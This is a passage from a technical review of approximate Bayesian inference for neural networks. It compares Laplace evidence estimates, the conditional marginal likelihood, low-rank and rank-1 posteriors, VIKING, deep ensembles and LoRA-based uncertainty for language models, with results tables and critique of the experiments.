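Immer, Bauer and their co-authors alternated between ordinary training and gradient ascent on the estimated evidence. In their image experiments, they computed the curvature every ten epochs and then took 100 gradient steps on the prior precisions. Each layer had one precision for its weights and another for its biases, which meant learning up to about 400 hyperparameters in a ResNet. With the Kronecker-factored GGN, training took about twice as long as usual. They treated the current weights as a peak of the posterior even in the middle of training, because including the gradient term that this assumption drops gave worse results.

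The first tests of the method used eight small regression datasets and networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Predictions came from the trained weights alone, so the covariance could affect them only through the learned hyperparameters. The full GGN gave a lower test NLL than cross-validation on seven datasets, and the diagonal GGN did so on six. On the energy dataset, the NLL was 0.55 with the full GGN, 0.53 with the Kronecker version, 0.69 with the diagonal GGN and 0.85 with the diagonal empirical Fisher, compared with 1.02 for cross-validation. These networks have at most about two weights per training example, so the earlier theory suggests only a modest bias.

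The image classifiers have between five and 25 weights per example. The table gives test accuracy and NLL.

| Dataset and network | Usual tuning | Kronecker GGN | Diagonal empirical Fisher | Diagonal GGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2%, 0.061 | 98.4%, 0.053 | 97.1%, 0.095 | 96.9%, 0.102 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.1%, 0.347 | 89.8%, 0.305 | 85.7%, 0.400 | 85.4%, 0.410 |
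| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 91.4%, 0.258 | 92.1%, 0.233 | 91.7%, 0.233 | 91.7%, 0.237 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4%, 0.680 | 80.5%, 0.644 | 80.2%, 0.600 | 80.0%, 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 83.7%, 1.060 | 86.1%, 0.595 | 85.8%, 0.464 | not given |

"Usual tuning" means cross-validation, except for the ResNet, which used published settings. The Kronecker version beat it in every row. In fully connected networks the diagonal versions did worse than cross-validation, which excessive regularisation would explain. In convolutional networks they did well, and on CIFAR-10 they had a lower NLL than the Kronecker version despite slightly lower accuracy. Stronger regularisation may happen to offset these classifiers' overconfidence, in which case the diagonal estimate gives good results despite being inaccurate.

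Good hyperparameters do not guarantee good error bars. On digits, a small classification dataset, hyperparameters selected with the full empirical Fisher gave a test NLL of 0.07 when predictions used only the trained weights. Averaging predictions over the Gaussian from the same method raised the NLL to 1.81. The empirical Fisher can understate the curvature, so that Gaussian was probably far too wide.

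### Blocks of weights and batches of data

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels*, extend the comparison between diagonal and full estimates to blocks of weights. An estimate that ignores correlations between blocks is never higher than the full Laplace estimate, and dividing the blocks further cannot raise it. This follows from the block version of Hadamard's inequality. The diagonal estimate, with one weight per block, is the lowest.

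They then compared these estimates on the same trained convolutional network. With about 16,000 weights and 1,000 training digits, the problem was small enough to use the full GGN. Using one block per layer gave almost the same estimate as the full matrix, and so did the Kronecker version. The diagonal estimate was much lower and peaked at a clearly different prior precision. Using it during training could fail badly.

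The same diagonal estimate did find the right value for another hyperparameter, which controls how invariant the network's predictions are to rotating a digit. The evidence can favor such invariance, but the training loss cannot, because a more constrained network cannot fit the training data better. The diagonal estimate was again too low, but by a similar amount at every setting, so it still peaked at the right value.

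All these estimates require a pass through the whole dataset for each update, because log det Λ is not a sum over examples. Immer and colleagues avoid this by dividing the examples into batches instead of the weights into blocks. They compute the penalty for each batch separately and add up the results. The total is again a lower bound on the evidence, and one randomly chosen batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The precision matrix for each batch is diagonal plus a low-rank part, whose rank is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs, so the method can keep all correlations between weights. The error comes from counting the same information again in every batch.

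The table compares these errors for the regression with 1,024 weights and 20 identical inputs. The penalty is ½ log det(I + H/α) or its approximation, computed at the true hyperparameters.

| How the penalty is computed | Penalty (nats) | Learned SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 2.3 | 4.95 |
| Two blocks of 512 weights | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Two batches of ten examples | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Twenty batches of one example | 17.8 | 0.45 |
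| Diagonal | 47.3 | 0.35 |

A few large blocks lose much less than a diagonal, although even two blocks halve the learned SNR. Small batches can be nearly as harmful as a diagonal. In digit experiments, Immer and colleagues also found that a small fraction of the data gave a better estimate than a diagonal computed on all the data, but very small subsets could make training fail.

When a Wide ResNet's invariances and prior were learned together on CIFAR-10, the full-data Kronecker estimate gave 93.2% accuracy. A version that used batches of 150 and one class output at a time gave 92.5% in a tenth of the time. The full-data method was impractical for a ResNet-50 with about 23 million weights on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Learning only the prior precisions from batches of 400 raised that network's accuracy from 45.6% to 53.0%, and learning invariances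 from batches of 60 gave 58.4%.

A tighter bound did not always select better hyperparameters. On CIFAR-10, estimates that kept all correlations between weights within a batch gave a log evidence of −0.87 per training example and a network with 86.8% accuracy. The Kronecker version with the same batch size gave a lower log evidence, −1.41, but a more accurate network, at 88.2%. The two log evidence values come from separately trained networks, so their difference does not measure the approximation error alone. Immer and colleagues recommend the Kronecker version in practice.

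### Ranking architectures

A poor estimate of the evidence can still rank architectures correctly if its bias is similar for every candidate. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* tests this with ResNets of different widths and depths, using the diagonal empirical Fisher and learning a prior for each layer. The rank correlation between estimated evidence and test accuracy (100% means identical rankings) was 91% on CIFAR-10 and about 90% across 30 networks on CIFAR-100.

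The estimate did not always favour smaller networks. On CIFAR-100, the log evidence per training example was −1.86 for a network with 0.6 million weights and −1.27 for one with 10.4 million, while accuracy rose from 67.4% to 72.8%. On CIFAR-10, deepening a ResNet from 20 to 110 layers gave it six times as many weights but lowered the estimate only from −0.88 to −0.94 and barely changed accuracy.

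Lotfi and colleagues used the same set-up with 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but also tried fixing the prior precision in advance. On CIFAR-100 with a precision of 100, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate. With precisions of 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the precision had little effect on the accuracies.

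Learning the precision made the correlation positive again, and the correlation was stronger when each layer had its own precision. With a single precision learned for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks and became positive only when Lotfi and colleagues added the ResNets. This suggests that the estimate was separating the two families more than ranking the networks within each.

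The penalty formula helps to explain these results. The penalty for a direction with a curvature of 1 is 0.005 nats when the prior precision is 100, and 3.5 nats when it is 0.001. With a vague prior, a larger network incurs this penalty in more directions, even if it predicts just as well. Lotfi and colleagues partly blame Laplace's method for penalising networks with many weights. But in linear regression the exact evidence includes the same penalty, so the experiments with fixed precisions cannot show how much of the problem comes from the approximation.

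### When the exact evidence selects the worse model

The chain rule of probability splits the log evidence into a sum of predictions:

log p(D) = Σ_i log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1})

The first term scores a prediction made before the model has seen any data, and it has the same weight as the last. Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the evidence is equivalent to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of held-out set and every choice of examples to hold out. With 1,000 examples, half the weight in that average goes to models that have seen fewer than 500 of them.

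Lotfi and colleagues show the consequences in a case where the evidence is exact. They generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then fitted one model with all nine frequencies and another with three. Both models gave every coefficient a prior variance of 1, although the true coefficients were smaller at higher frequencies. The log evidence was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, but the larger model fitted the true function much better. The larger model made better predictions after about 50 points, but its evidence stayed lower until there were 297.

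The prior, not the number of frequencies, caused the problem here. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the larger model a prior that matched the true coefficients, it predicted well from both small and large datasets.

Maximising the exact evidence can also give poor hyperparameters. In another test, Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a known lengthscale, the distance over which the function changes appreciably. The lengthscales that maximised the evidence were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, so the learned functions were too smooth. A diagonal approximation also tends to make a model underfit, so the two errors can add up.

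The opposite error can occur when there are very many hyperparameters. Lotfi and colleagues used a neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained the network's weights by maximising the evidence. The prior mean overfitted the training data, and the predictions were overconfident away from that data. This can happen because the evidence averages over a model's uncertain weights but not over its hyperparameters, which here included the network's weights.

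For a related reason, Fortuin (2026), a co-author of the 2021 ResNet rankings, is cautious about comparing different architectures. *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* argues that different model classes have no common measure of simplicity, because a prior has meaning only for the parameters it covers. Two networks' evidence values can still be compared, since both are probabilities of the same data. But each value depends on both the architecture and its prior, and a standard Gaussian on the weights may suit one architecture better than another.

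### Errors that Laplace's method adds

Lotfi and colleagues use a one-weight model to isolate the approximation error. The observations have mean sin(w), and w has a uniform prior between −a and a. The posterior repeats every 2π, so widening the prior adds new peaks that fit equally well, and the true evidence stays roughly constant. Laplace's method includes only one peak, so its estimate halves each time a doubles. Using this estimate to choose the prior's width would make the prior too narrow, even if the curvature at the peak were accurate.

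The symmetries described earlier have a similar effect when one compares widths. If the equivalent copies of each peak are well separated, fitting a Gaussian to only one of them lowers the estimated log evidence for a layer of 100 tanh units by 250 nats relative to a layer of 50. Adding the logarithm of the number of copies corrects this, but the estimate still omits other peaks that make different predictions.

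### The conditional marginal likelihood

To reduce the influence of the prior, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms of the sum. Their conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML) is

log p(y_m, …, y_N | y_1, …, y_{m−1}) = Σ_{i=m}^{N} log p(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1})

One can estimate the conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML) by fitting a posterior to the first m − 1 examples, drawing weights from it, and taking the log of the average joint probability they give to the remaining labels. In the sine-wave example, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points reversed the ranking, with a CLML of 28.9 for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one. For the 25 image classifiers, the CLML correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior precisions.

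The largest convolutional networks were exceptions. They had good accuracy but poor CLML because their mistakes were overconfident. Rescaling their output probabilities improved the agreement between CLML and accuracy. Lotfi and colleagues obtained similar results when they drew the weights by Monte Carlo sampling, so the advantage does not depend on Laplace's method.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the CLML can still select the worse model when data are limited, because it averages performance from m to N, while the user cares about performance at the end. For example, suppose one model has a steady loss of 1.0 nat per example, while another model's loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.5. The second averages 1.25 and gets the worse CLML, although it is the better model by the end of training. Kirsch expects this failure when the model with the more suitable prior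 also makes less accurate assumptions about the data, and he demonstrates it with a simple binary regression. Holding out fewer examples shortens the range being averaged but makes the score noisier.

The conditional log marginal likelihood (CLML) also needs a good covariance. It replaces the log-determinant with predictions from an approximate posterior, and a diagonal posterior usually has too much predictive variance on held-out examples that resemble the training data. Predictions for the held-out labels all depend on the same uncertain weights, so the labels' joint probability depends on correlations between predictions, which a diagonal covariance can get wrong.

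### Comparison with the data-emphasized ELBO

Harvey and colleagues compared the data-emphasized ELBO, their reweighted objective from the previous section, with the Laplace evidence and the CLML, using a diagonal empirical Fisher for both. On the ResNet-50 transfer task, selecting hyperparameters took 4.7 hours with the Laplace evidence and 2.2 hours with the data-emphasized ELBO, because estimating the curvature roughly doubles the length of a training run. Across their image and text classifiers, they report that the data-emphasized ELBO fitted the data at least as well as the Laplace methods, even though it used only an isotropic covariance. In the experiments on networks, the CLML needs a separate run for each candidate setting, so it loses the main practical advantage of learning hyperparameters by gradient ascent.

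In a regression with 1,024 random Fourier features, the data-emphasized ELBO also came closest to the exact posterior's mean and variance near the data. The ordinary ELBO performs badly in such models, as does the diagonal Laplace estimate, so reweighting the data probably matters more here than choosing between variational inference and Laplace. The comparison does not show how well the data-emphasized ELBO would perform against a Kronecker-factored Laplace estimate, which did better than the diagonal one in fully connected networks and came close to the full GGN in the small convolutional network.

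## How much does a richer covariance, or modelling fewer weights, improve results?

Posteriors that keep some correlations between weights, or that cover far fewer quantities, have usually scored better than diagonal ones. But many of the diagonal baselines did worse than an ordinary network with no weight uncertainty, so beating them proves little. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, usually have the lowest NLL.

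### Adding low-rank columns

The clearest evidence comes from models small enough for a full covariance. In 2018, Mishkin and colleagues compared SLANG, which puts its k columns in the precision, with the best diagonal and the best full Gaussian for logistic regression. On a task with 256 weights, telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the test NLL was 0.138 for the diagonal, 0.132 with one column, 0.131 with ten and 0.130 for the full covariance. One column gave most of the improvement, but even the full covariance lowered the NLL by only 0.008. The KL divergence from the full Gaussian (averaged over both directions) fell much more, by a factor of about 5 with one column and 16 with ten. On another dataset, a1a, ten columns cut the divergence by a factor of 11, but every method had the same NLL.

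The results for neural networks were less consistent. On eight regression datasets, using one hidden layer of 50 units, SLANG with one column had a lower (better) NLL than Bayes by Backprop on five. SLANG's NLL was 1.12 on the energy data, against 1.45 for Bayes by Backprop, but 1.88 against 1.56 on the yacht data. On the MNIST handwritten digits, using two hidden layers of 400 units, SLANG's error was 2.00% with one column, 1.81% with four, 1.92% with eight and 1.73% with 32. Bayes by Backprop had an error of 1.82%, so SLANG's best result was nine fewer misclassified images out of 10,000. The Bayes by Backprop figure came from another team's experiment.

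In 2020, Tomczak and colleagues applied low-rank covariances to much larger networks. When they also learned the diagonal, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached the same NLL on MNIST with zero, five or ten columns. When they fixed the diagonal at a tiny constant, adding columns lowered the NLL from 0.076 to 0.057. The table gives their results for this nearly pure low-rank form in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier.

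| Posterior | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 87.7% | 0.523 | 0.080 | 59.2% | 2.111 | 0.218 |
| Learned diagonal | 76.6% | 0.697 | 0.071 | 41.1% | 2.239 | 0.100 |
| Low-rank, k = 1 | 87.0% | 0.413 | 0.044 | 57.8% | 1.819 | 0.154 |
| Low-rank, k = 2 | 87.1% | 0.395 | 0.033 | 57.9% | 1.747 | 0.134 |
| Low-rank, k = 4 | 87.2% | 0.382 | 0.018 | 58.1% | 1.634 | 0.096 |

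Adding columns steadily improved the NLL and ECE but barely changed accuracy. At k = 4, it required up to six passes through each layer, compared with two for a diagonal posterior and one for an ordinary network.

The large gap between the diagonal and low-rank rows does not measure the value of correlations, because much of it may come from the low-rank form having less noise. That form removes nearly all random variation in the weights outside k directions per layer, so its accuracy stays close to that of the ordinary network. The gap also depends on how the diagonal was trained. Tomczak and colleagues quote 84.3% accuracy and an NLL of 0.477 for VOGN, the diagonal method that preceded IVON, with the same architecture and dataset. That accuracy is 7.6 percentage points above their own diagonal baseline and only 3.0 below their best low-rank result.

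More columns did not always help. When AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was trained on the 5,000 images of STL-10, going from one column to four lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 56.1% and raised the NLL from 1.09 to 1.18. With LeNet, a small convolutional network, a learned diagonal had a lower NLL on CIFAR-10 than five columns did (0.858 against 0.871).

SWAG, which takes its low-rank columns from the path of training, also improved predicted probabilities more than accuracy. In the published CIFAR-10 results that Dusenberry and colleagues quote, accuracy was 96.4% with or without SWAG, but the NLL fell from 0.129 to 0.112 and the ECE from 0.017 to 0.009. The baseline was an ordinary network, so the comparison does not separate the effect of SWAG's low-rank part from that of its diagonal. As described earlier, the low-rank part made no difference on CIFAR-100 but more than halved the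 ECE on ImageNet.

These methods are now mostly of historical interest for training from scratch. Mishkin and colleagues tested SLANG only on fully connected networks, partly because it needs a separate gradient for each training example. IVON, published in 2024, avoids this requirement but doesn't model correlations between weights.

### Fewer random quantities

In several experiments, researchers simplified the posterior further, often without loss. Swiatkowski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a diagonal covariance, then replaced each layer's matrix of standard deviations with a low-rank one. At rank 2, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 83.2%, while the NLL rose from 0.495 to 0.503 and the ECE from 0.048 to 0.054. At rank 1, the results were clearly worse, with an accuracy of 81.7%, an NLL of 0.658 and an ECE of 0.164.

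Rank 1 failed even though a rank-1 table explained most of the variation by the paper's measure. That measure doesn't subtract the average first, so any table of nearly equal positive numbers would score close to 100%. The small differences that rank 1 misses evidently affect predictions.

Imposing the structure from the start of training, which gives the k-tied Normal, also worked in most cases:

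| Network and dataset | Parameters, diagonal | Parameters, rank 2 | Accuracy, diagonal | Accuracy, rank 2 | NLL, diagonal | NLL, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 957,000 | 484,000 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.133 | 0.129 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 4.41 million | 2.27 million | 43.9% | 44.3% | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 2.82 million | 2.69 million | 79.5% | 78.2% | 0.478 | 0.484 |

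The recurrent network lost about a point of accuracy. It saved only 5% of its parameters because the researchers applied the restriction to just part of the network. In a timing test on a small network, a training step took 2.0 milliseconds without weight uncertainty, 7.2 with a diagonal posterior and 6.1 with the rank-2 version.

A rank-1 model treats the main weight matrices as known and puts a distribution only on the vectors that rescale their rows and columns. Dusenberry and colleagues used a mixture of four Gaussians over these vectors. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.3%, and lowered the NLL from 0.943 to 0.886 and the ECE from 0.039 to 0.017. On CIFAR-10, they also trained a Wide ResNet of 36.5 million weights with a diagonal Gaussian over every weight. Despite an extensive search for good settings, it reached only 94.7% accuracy and an NLL of 0.214,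 compared with 96.0% and 0.159 for the ordinary version and 96.3% and 0.128 for the rank-1 version.

A mixture of four networks might help simply because of the averaging. Comparison with BatchEnsemble, an earlier method, is a test of this, because BatchEnsemble also learns several pairs of rescaling vectors but adds no noise to them. On CIFAR-10 its NLL was 0.143, about halfway between those of the ordinary and rank-1 networks. On ImageNet its NLL was 0.951, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, so the gain there depended on the Gaussian noise around each pair.

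The memory increase is small, though probably larger than the 0.4% that Dusenberry and colleagues give for a mixture of ten. They report 26.0 million parameters for the mixture of four, about 1.6% more than the 25.6 million in the plain ResNet-50. Compute grows much more, because every mixture component processes every example during training. Results on CIFAR-10 improved as the mixture grew from one component to eight, then declined at 16. The researchers suspect the decline occurred because they had to use fewer distinct images per step to fit the larger mixture into memory.

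In the most recent of these methods, Toure and Stephens restrict the weight matrices themselves to a low rank. They tested it on intensive-care records, film reviews and air pollution data from Beijing. They then tested how well the models detected unfamiliar inputs, using records of newborns, news articles and data from Guangzhou. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, with 0.5 being chance.

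| Task and measure | Ordinary | Diagonal | Low-rank weights | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, NLL | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Intensive care, AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | – | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Intensive care, parameters | 22,400 | 44,800 | 13,600 | 112,000 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 81.2% | 75.2% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews, NLL | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
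| Film reviews, AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | – | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
| Film reviews, parameters | 9.9 million | 19.8 million | 1.5 million | 49.6 million |
| Air pollution, mean absolute error | 10.79 | 10.55 | 10.63 | 10.45 |
| Air pollution, AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | – | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |

The low-rank model recognised unfamiliar inputs better than the diagonal one on all three tasks, but only the difference on air pollution was large compared with the variation between runs. On both classification tasks, the low-rank model had a worse NLL than the ordinary network. The table leaves out the ordinary network's AUROC because uncertainty in classification was measured by disagreement between sampled networks, which is always zero for a single network.

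The film review model was a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its low-rank version trained in 8.2 minutes, compared with 23.1 for the diagonal and 64.7 for the ensemble. But when Toure and Stephens timed the methods under matched conditions, an epoch took 5.9 seconds for the low-rank version and 6.5 for the diagonal, so most of the difference in total time must come from something other than the speed of each epoch. The memory saving was larger, with a peak of 358 megabytes instead of 721.

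Low-rank matrices also restrict the average weights, which could improve accuracy even without any uncertainty in the weights. None of the six main methods compared was a low-rank network with fixed weights, so the results do not show how much of the gain over the diagonal posterior comes from the correlated posterior.

### Correlating every weight with two variances

A covariance can involve all the weights and still have very few adjustable numbers. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, divide weight space into two perpendicular parts. The first, called the kernel, contains the directions in which a small step leaves the loss on every training example unchanged. The second, the image, contains all directions perpendicular to the kernel. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the kernel, the covariance is

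S = σ_ker² UUᵀ + σ_im² (I − UUᵀ)

Training directly learns only the mean and the two variances. The mean and the data determine U, which generally mixes all the weights. With N training examples, the image has at most N dimensions, so a network with 272,000 weights trained on 50,000 examples has a kernel of at least 222,000 dimensions.

This structure suits the regressions in the earlier sections because its precision is an isotropic term plus a low-rank term, the form that matched the exact posterior when data informed only a few directions. For the regression with 1,024 weights and one informed direction, setting σ_ker² to 1 and σ_im² to 0.01 gives the exact posterior. However, all informed directions must share one variance. If two of them have exact variances of 0.01 and 0.1, the best shared value is 0.018, which is 1.8 times too large for the first and 5.5 times too small for the second.

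Training needs random samples but does not need the matrix U. Let J be the matrix whose N rows are the per-example loss gradients.

1. Draw a vector ε of P standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Project it onto the kernel: ε_ker = ε − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jε.
3. Take the remainder as the image part: ε_im = ε − ε_ker.
4. Form the sample w = m + σ_ker ε_ker + σ_im ε_im.

Computing the KL term requires only the kernel's dimension R, which can be estimated by averaging εᵀε_ker over samples. The covariance has R eigenvalues equal to σ_ker² and P − R equal to σ_im², which together give its determinant. The prior variance is tied to σ_ker², so directions that the data don't inform keep their prior variance, as they do in exact linear regression.

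The projection is the expensive step, because JJᵀ has a row and a column for every training example. Fadel and colleagues approximate it one minibatch at a time with an iterative solver. The kernel also moves whenever the mean changes, so at each step they mix the previous projected vector with fresh noise before projecting again:

ε ← projection of ( √γ ε + √(1 − γ) η )

where η is new Gaussian noise and γ is between 0 and 1. Without fresh noise (γ = 1), a small network reached the highest training accuracy but generalised worse.

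Each projection uses ten solver iterations, each requiring a backward pass, whereas ordinary training needs one backward pass per step. The researchers estimate that 50 epochs of VIKING take roughly as much compute as 300 epochs of a simple sampling method, or about six times as much per epoch. Starting from a partly trained network saves time, but VIKING could get stuck when they first trained the network to full convergence.

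The table compares VIKING with other methods on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet with 272,000 weights, and the Imagenette network is a ResNet-34 with 21.7 million. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Confidence | NLL | Imagenette accuracy | Confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
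| Ordinary network | 82.4% | 86.9% | 0.536 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 0.481 |
| IVON | 83.5% | 76.3% | 0.817 | 87.6% | 84.9% | 0.656 |
| VIKING | 87.7% | 89.3% | 0.407 | 88.7% | 90.6% | 0.403 |
| SWAG | 86.5% | 91.4% | 0.445 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.4% | 94.4% | 0.406 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of five | 91.9% | 89.1% | 0.486 | – | – | – |

IVON's confidence was seven percentage points below its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly six points below on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The linear theory predicts this underconfidence for a diagonal covariance when a model has more weights than examples. On MNIST, where the network had fewer weights than training images, IVON's confidence and accuracy were almost equal.

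Fadel and colleagues also found that IVON had learned nearly identical variances for all the weights on CIFAR-10, and took this as a sign of an inaccurate posterior. In the linear theory, however, the best diagonal variances all stay close to the prior variance when the data's information is spread thinly over many weights, so IVON could have found the diagonal optimum and still have nearly identical variances. Or the variances may have barely moved from their shared initial value.

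VIKING also recognised unfamiliar images better than IVON or an ordinary network. With Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as the familiar data and MNIST digits as the unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for IVON and 0.73 for the ordinary network. An earlier method that uses only the kernel directions, and adds them after training, scored 0.91.

The comparison with IVON has several weaknesses. The VIKING team ran IVON themselves and chose its batch size, learning rate and number of epochs by grid search. For VIKING, they also searched over the weight on the KL term, which works like a temperature and can correct underconfident predictions. Shen and colleagues, who developed IVON, reported that it matched or beat Adam in training ResNets on ImageNet and gave better uncertainty estimates. In the table, IVON is more accurate than the ordinary network on both datasets, but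 its NLL is much worse, which conflicts with the reported improvement in uncertainty estimates. A better-tuned IVON might close part of the gap.

The other baselines are also hard to interpret. A last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and rarely changes its most probable class, yet its accuracy was seven points above the ordinary network's, so the two results must come from differently trained networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble had an NLL of 0.670 and the ordinary network 0.410. Averaging the members' probabilities cannot give a higher NLL than the members' average NLL, so either these members were unusually poor or the calculation was different.

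By the team's own calibration measure, VIKING did better than IVON on CIFAR-10 (0.041 against 0.086) and slightly worse on Imagenette (0.077 against 0.069). The team calls this measure ECE, but it cannot be the ECE defined in the first section, because some reported values are too large. In any bin, accuracy and confidence differ by at most the error rate plus one minus the confidence. This limits the ECE for last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10 to 0.106 + 0.056 = 0.162, but the reported value is 0.704. VIKING's value on MNIST, 0.096, also exceeds its limit of 0.017.

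### A full covariance over a few weights

If a full covariance is too large for the whole network, one can use it for only part of the network, usually the last layer, and fix the other weights at their trained values. In the small ResNet above, the last layer turns 64 features into ten class scores and has 650 weights, so its full covariance requires storing 212,000 numbers, fewer than the network has weights. This is not always feasible for larger networks. ResNet-50 has about two million weights in its last layer on ImageNet, and their full covariance would take about 17 terabytes.

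If only the last layer is Bayesian, its posterior for regression is exact, as in the first section, which avoids the errors of a diagonal covariance. But the fixed feature extractor limits what the model can be uncertain about. If it maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, both get the same predictive variance.

Subnetwork inference, which Erik Daxberger and others proposed in 2021, instead picks a small subset of weights from anywhere in a trained network, choosing those that matter most for the predictive uncertainty, and computes a full Laplace covariance over them. Storing this covariance for 40,000 weights takes 6.4 gigabytes, or half that if one stores only the distinct entries. Selecting the weights requires an estimate of each weight's variance, which the method gets from a diagonal approximation.

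Networks with only some random weights can also do as well as fully random ones when both use simple covariances. Dusenberry and colleagues compared recurrent networks that predict deaths in hospital from medical records, averaging results over 25 training runs. The NLL was 0.221 with a distribution over every weight, 0.212 with a distribution over only the embeddings (the vectors that represent medical codes), and 0.213 with no weight uncertainty. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors, including Farquhar, compared partly and fully random networks across eight datasets and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. This fits Foong and colleagues' construction in an earlier section, where a single random weight supplied all the predictive variance.

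Keeping correlations between neurons is another way to reduce the size of the problem, since a network has far fewer neurons than weights. *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (Wright, Jing and colleagues, 2026) treats the layers as steps in time. A forward pass carries the mean and covariance of the neurons' outputs from layer to layer, and a backward pass updates the weights from a single example without gradient descent. Earlier versions of this approach ignored correlations between neurons, and the new method was generally more accurate in tests that included adapting a robot's control model to changed conditions.

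### Deep ensembles as the yardstick

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predicted probabilities. It needs no prior or covariance. Its members can settle in different modes of the posterior, which a single Gaussian cannot cover. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and prediction compute of one.

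Enough of the experiments use rank-1 factors to allow a comparison across tasks. The table gives the test NLL. The first four rows come from Dusenberry and colleagues and the last two from Toure and Stephens.

| Task | Ordinary | Diagonal | Rank-1 factors | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.875 | 1.030 | 0.692 | 0.666 |
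| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.943 | – | 0.886 | 0.877 |
| Medical records, recurrent | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| Intensive care, fully connected | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
| Film reviews, Transformer | 0.490 | 0.552 | 0.507 | 0.434 |

The diagonal posterior was worse than the ordinary network on all five tasks where both were tested. The ensemble had the lowest NLL on every task except intensive care. Rank-1 factors came close to the ensemble on the first four tasks and used a small fraction of its extra memory, but they did worse than the ordinary network on the last two, where a different team tested them.

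An ensemble doesn't have to use more memory than one large network. Dusenberry and colleagues also tested an ensemble of narrower Wide ResNets with the same total number of weights as the single network. On CIFAR-10, its NLL was 0.115, almost the same as the full-size ensemble's and better than the 0.128 of Gaussian rank-1 factors. On CIFAR-100, the small ensemble and the rank-1 network had nearly equal NLLs of 0.694 and 0.692.

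Ensembles did worse on some inputs that differed from the training data. On CIFAR-10 test images degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions, the full-size ensemble had 77.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.81. Rank-1 factors with Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values more often than Gaussians, had 80.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.74. In the air pollution task, the ensemble's prediction intervals contained only 31% of the test values, compared with 79% for low-rank weights.

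Toure and Stephens found that, on film reviews, an ensemble of five low-rank Bayesian networks was much better calibrated than a single one and better at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

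## What do these approximations achieve on large language models?

Most researchers who want weight uncertainty in a large language model use a posterior over its LoRA weights alone. The model's predicted probabilities are then much better calibrated than after ordinary fine-tuning. On the usual question-answering tests, though, rescaling the ordinary model's outputs by a single number often improves calibration about as much. The case for the Bayesian methods is stronger when the model is used to select its own training examples.

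### Why only the LoRA weights are random

The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to a layer's frozen weights W₀ is a product BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns and r is often 8. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, by training 4.5 million LoRA weights. A diagonal covariance over the LoRA weights takes about 18 megabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for one over all the model's weights.

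The frozen weights get zero variance, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about what the model learned before fine-tuning. In linear regression with exact inference, treating some weights as known never raises the predictive variance at any input and usually lowers it. A diagonal covariance over the remaining weights tends to raise the predictive variance on the training data, so the two errors may partly cancel.

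If only A is random, every random change to a layer's output lies in the r-dimensional space spanned by B's columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the covariance of its 16.8 million weights has rank at most 32,768. This only loosely resembles the pure low-rank form, which makes linear models overfit. LoRA's directions are trained to fit the task, whereas the best pure low-rank covariance covers the directions the data constrain least.

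### What each method makes random

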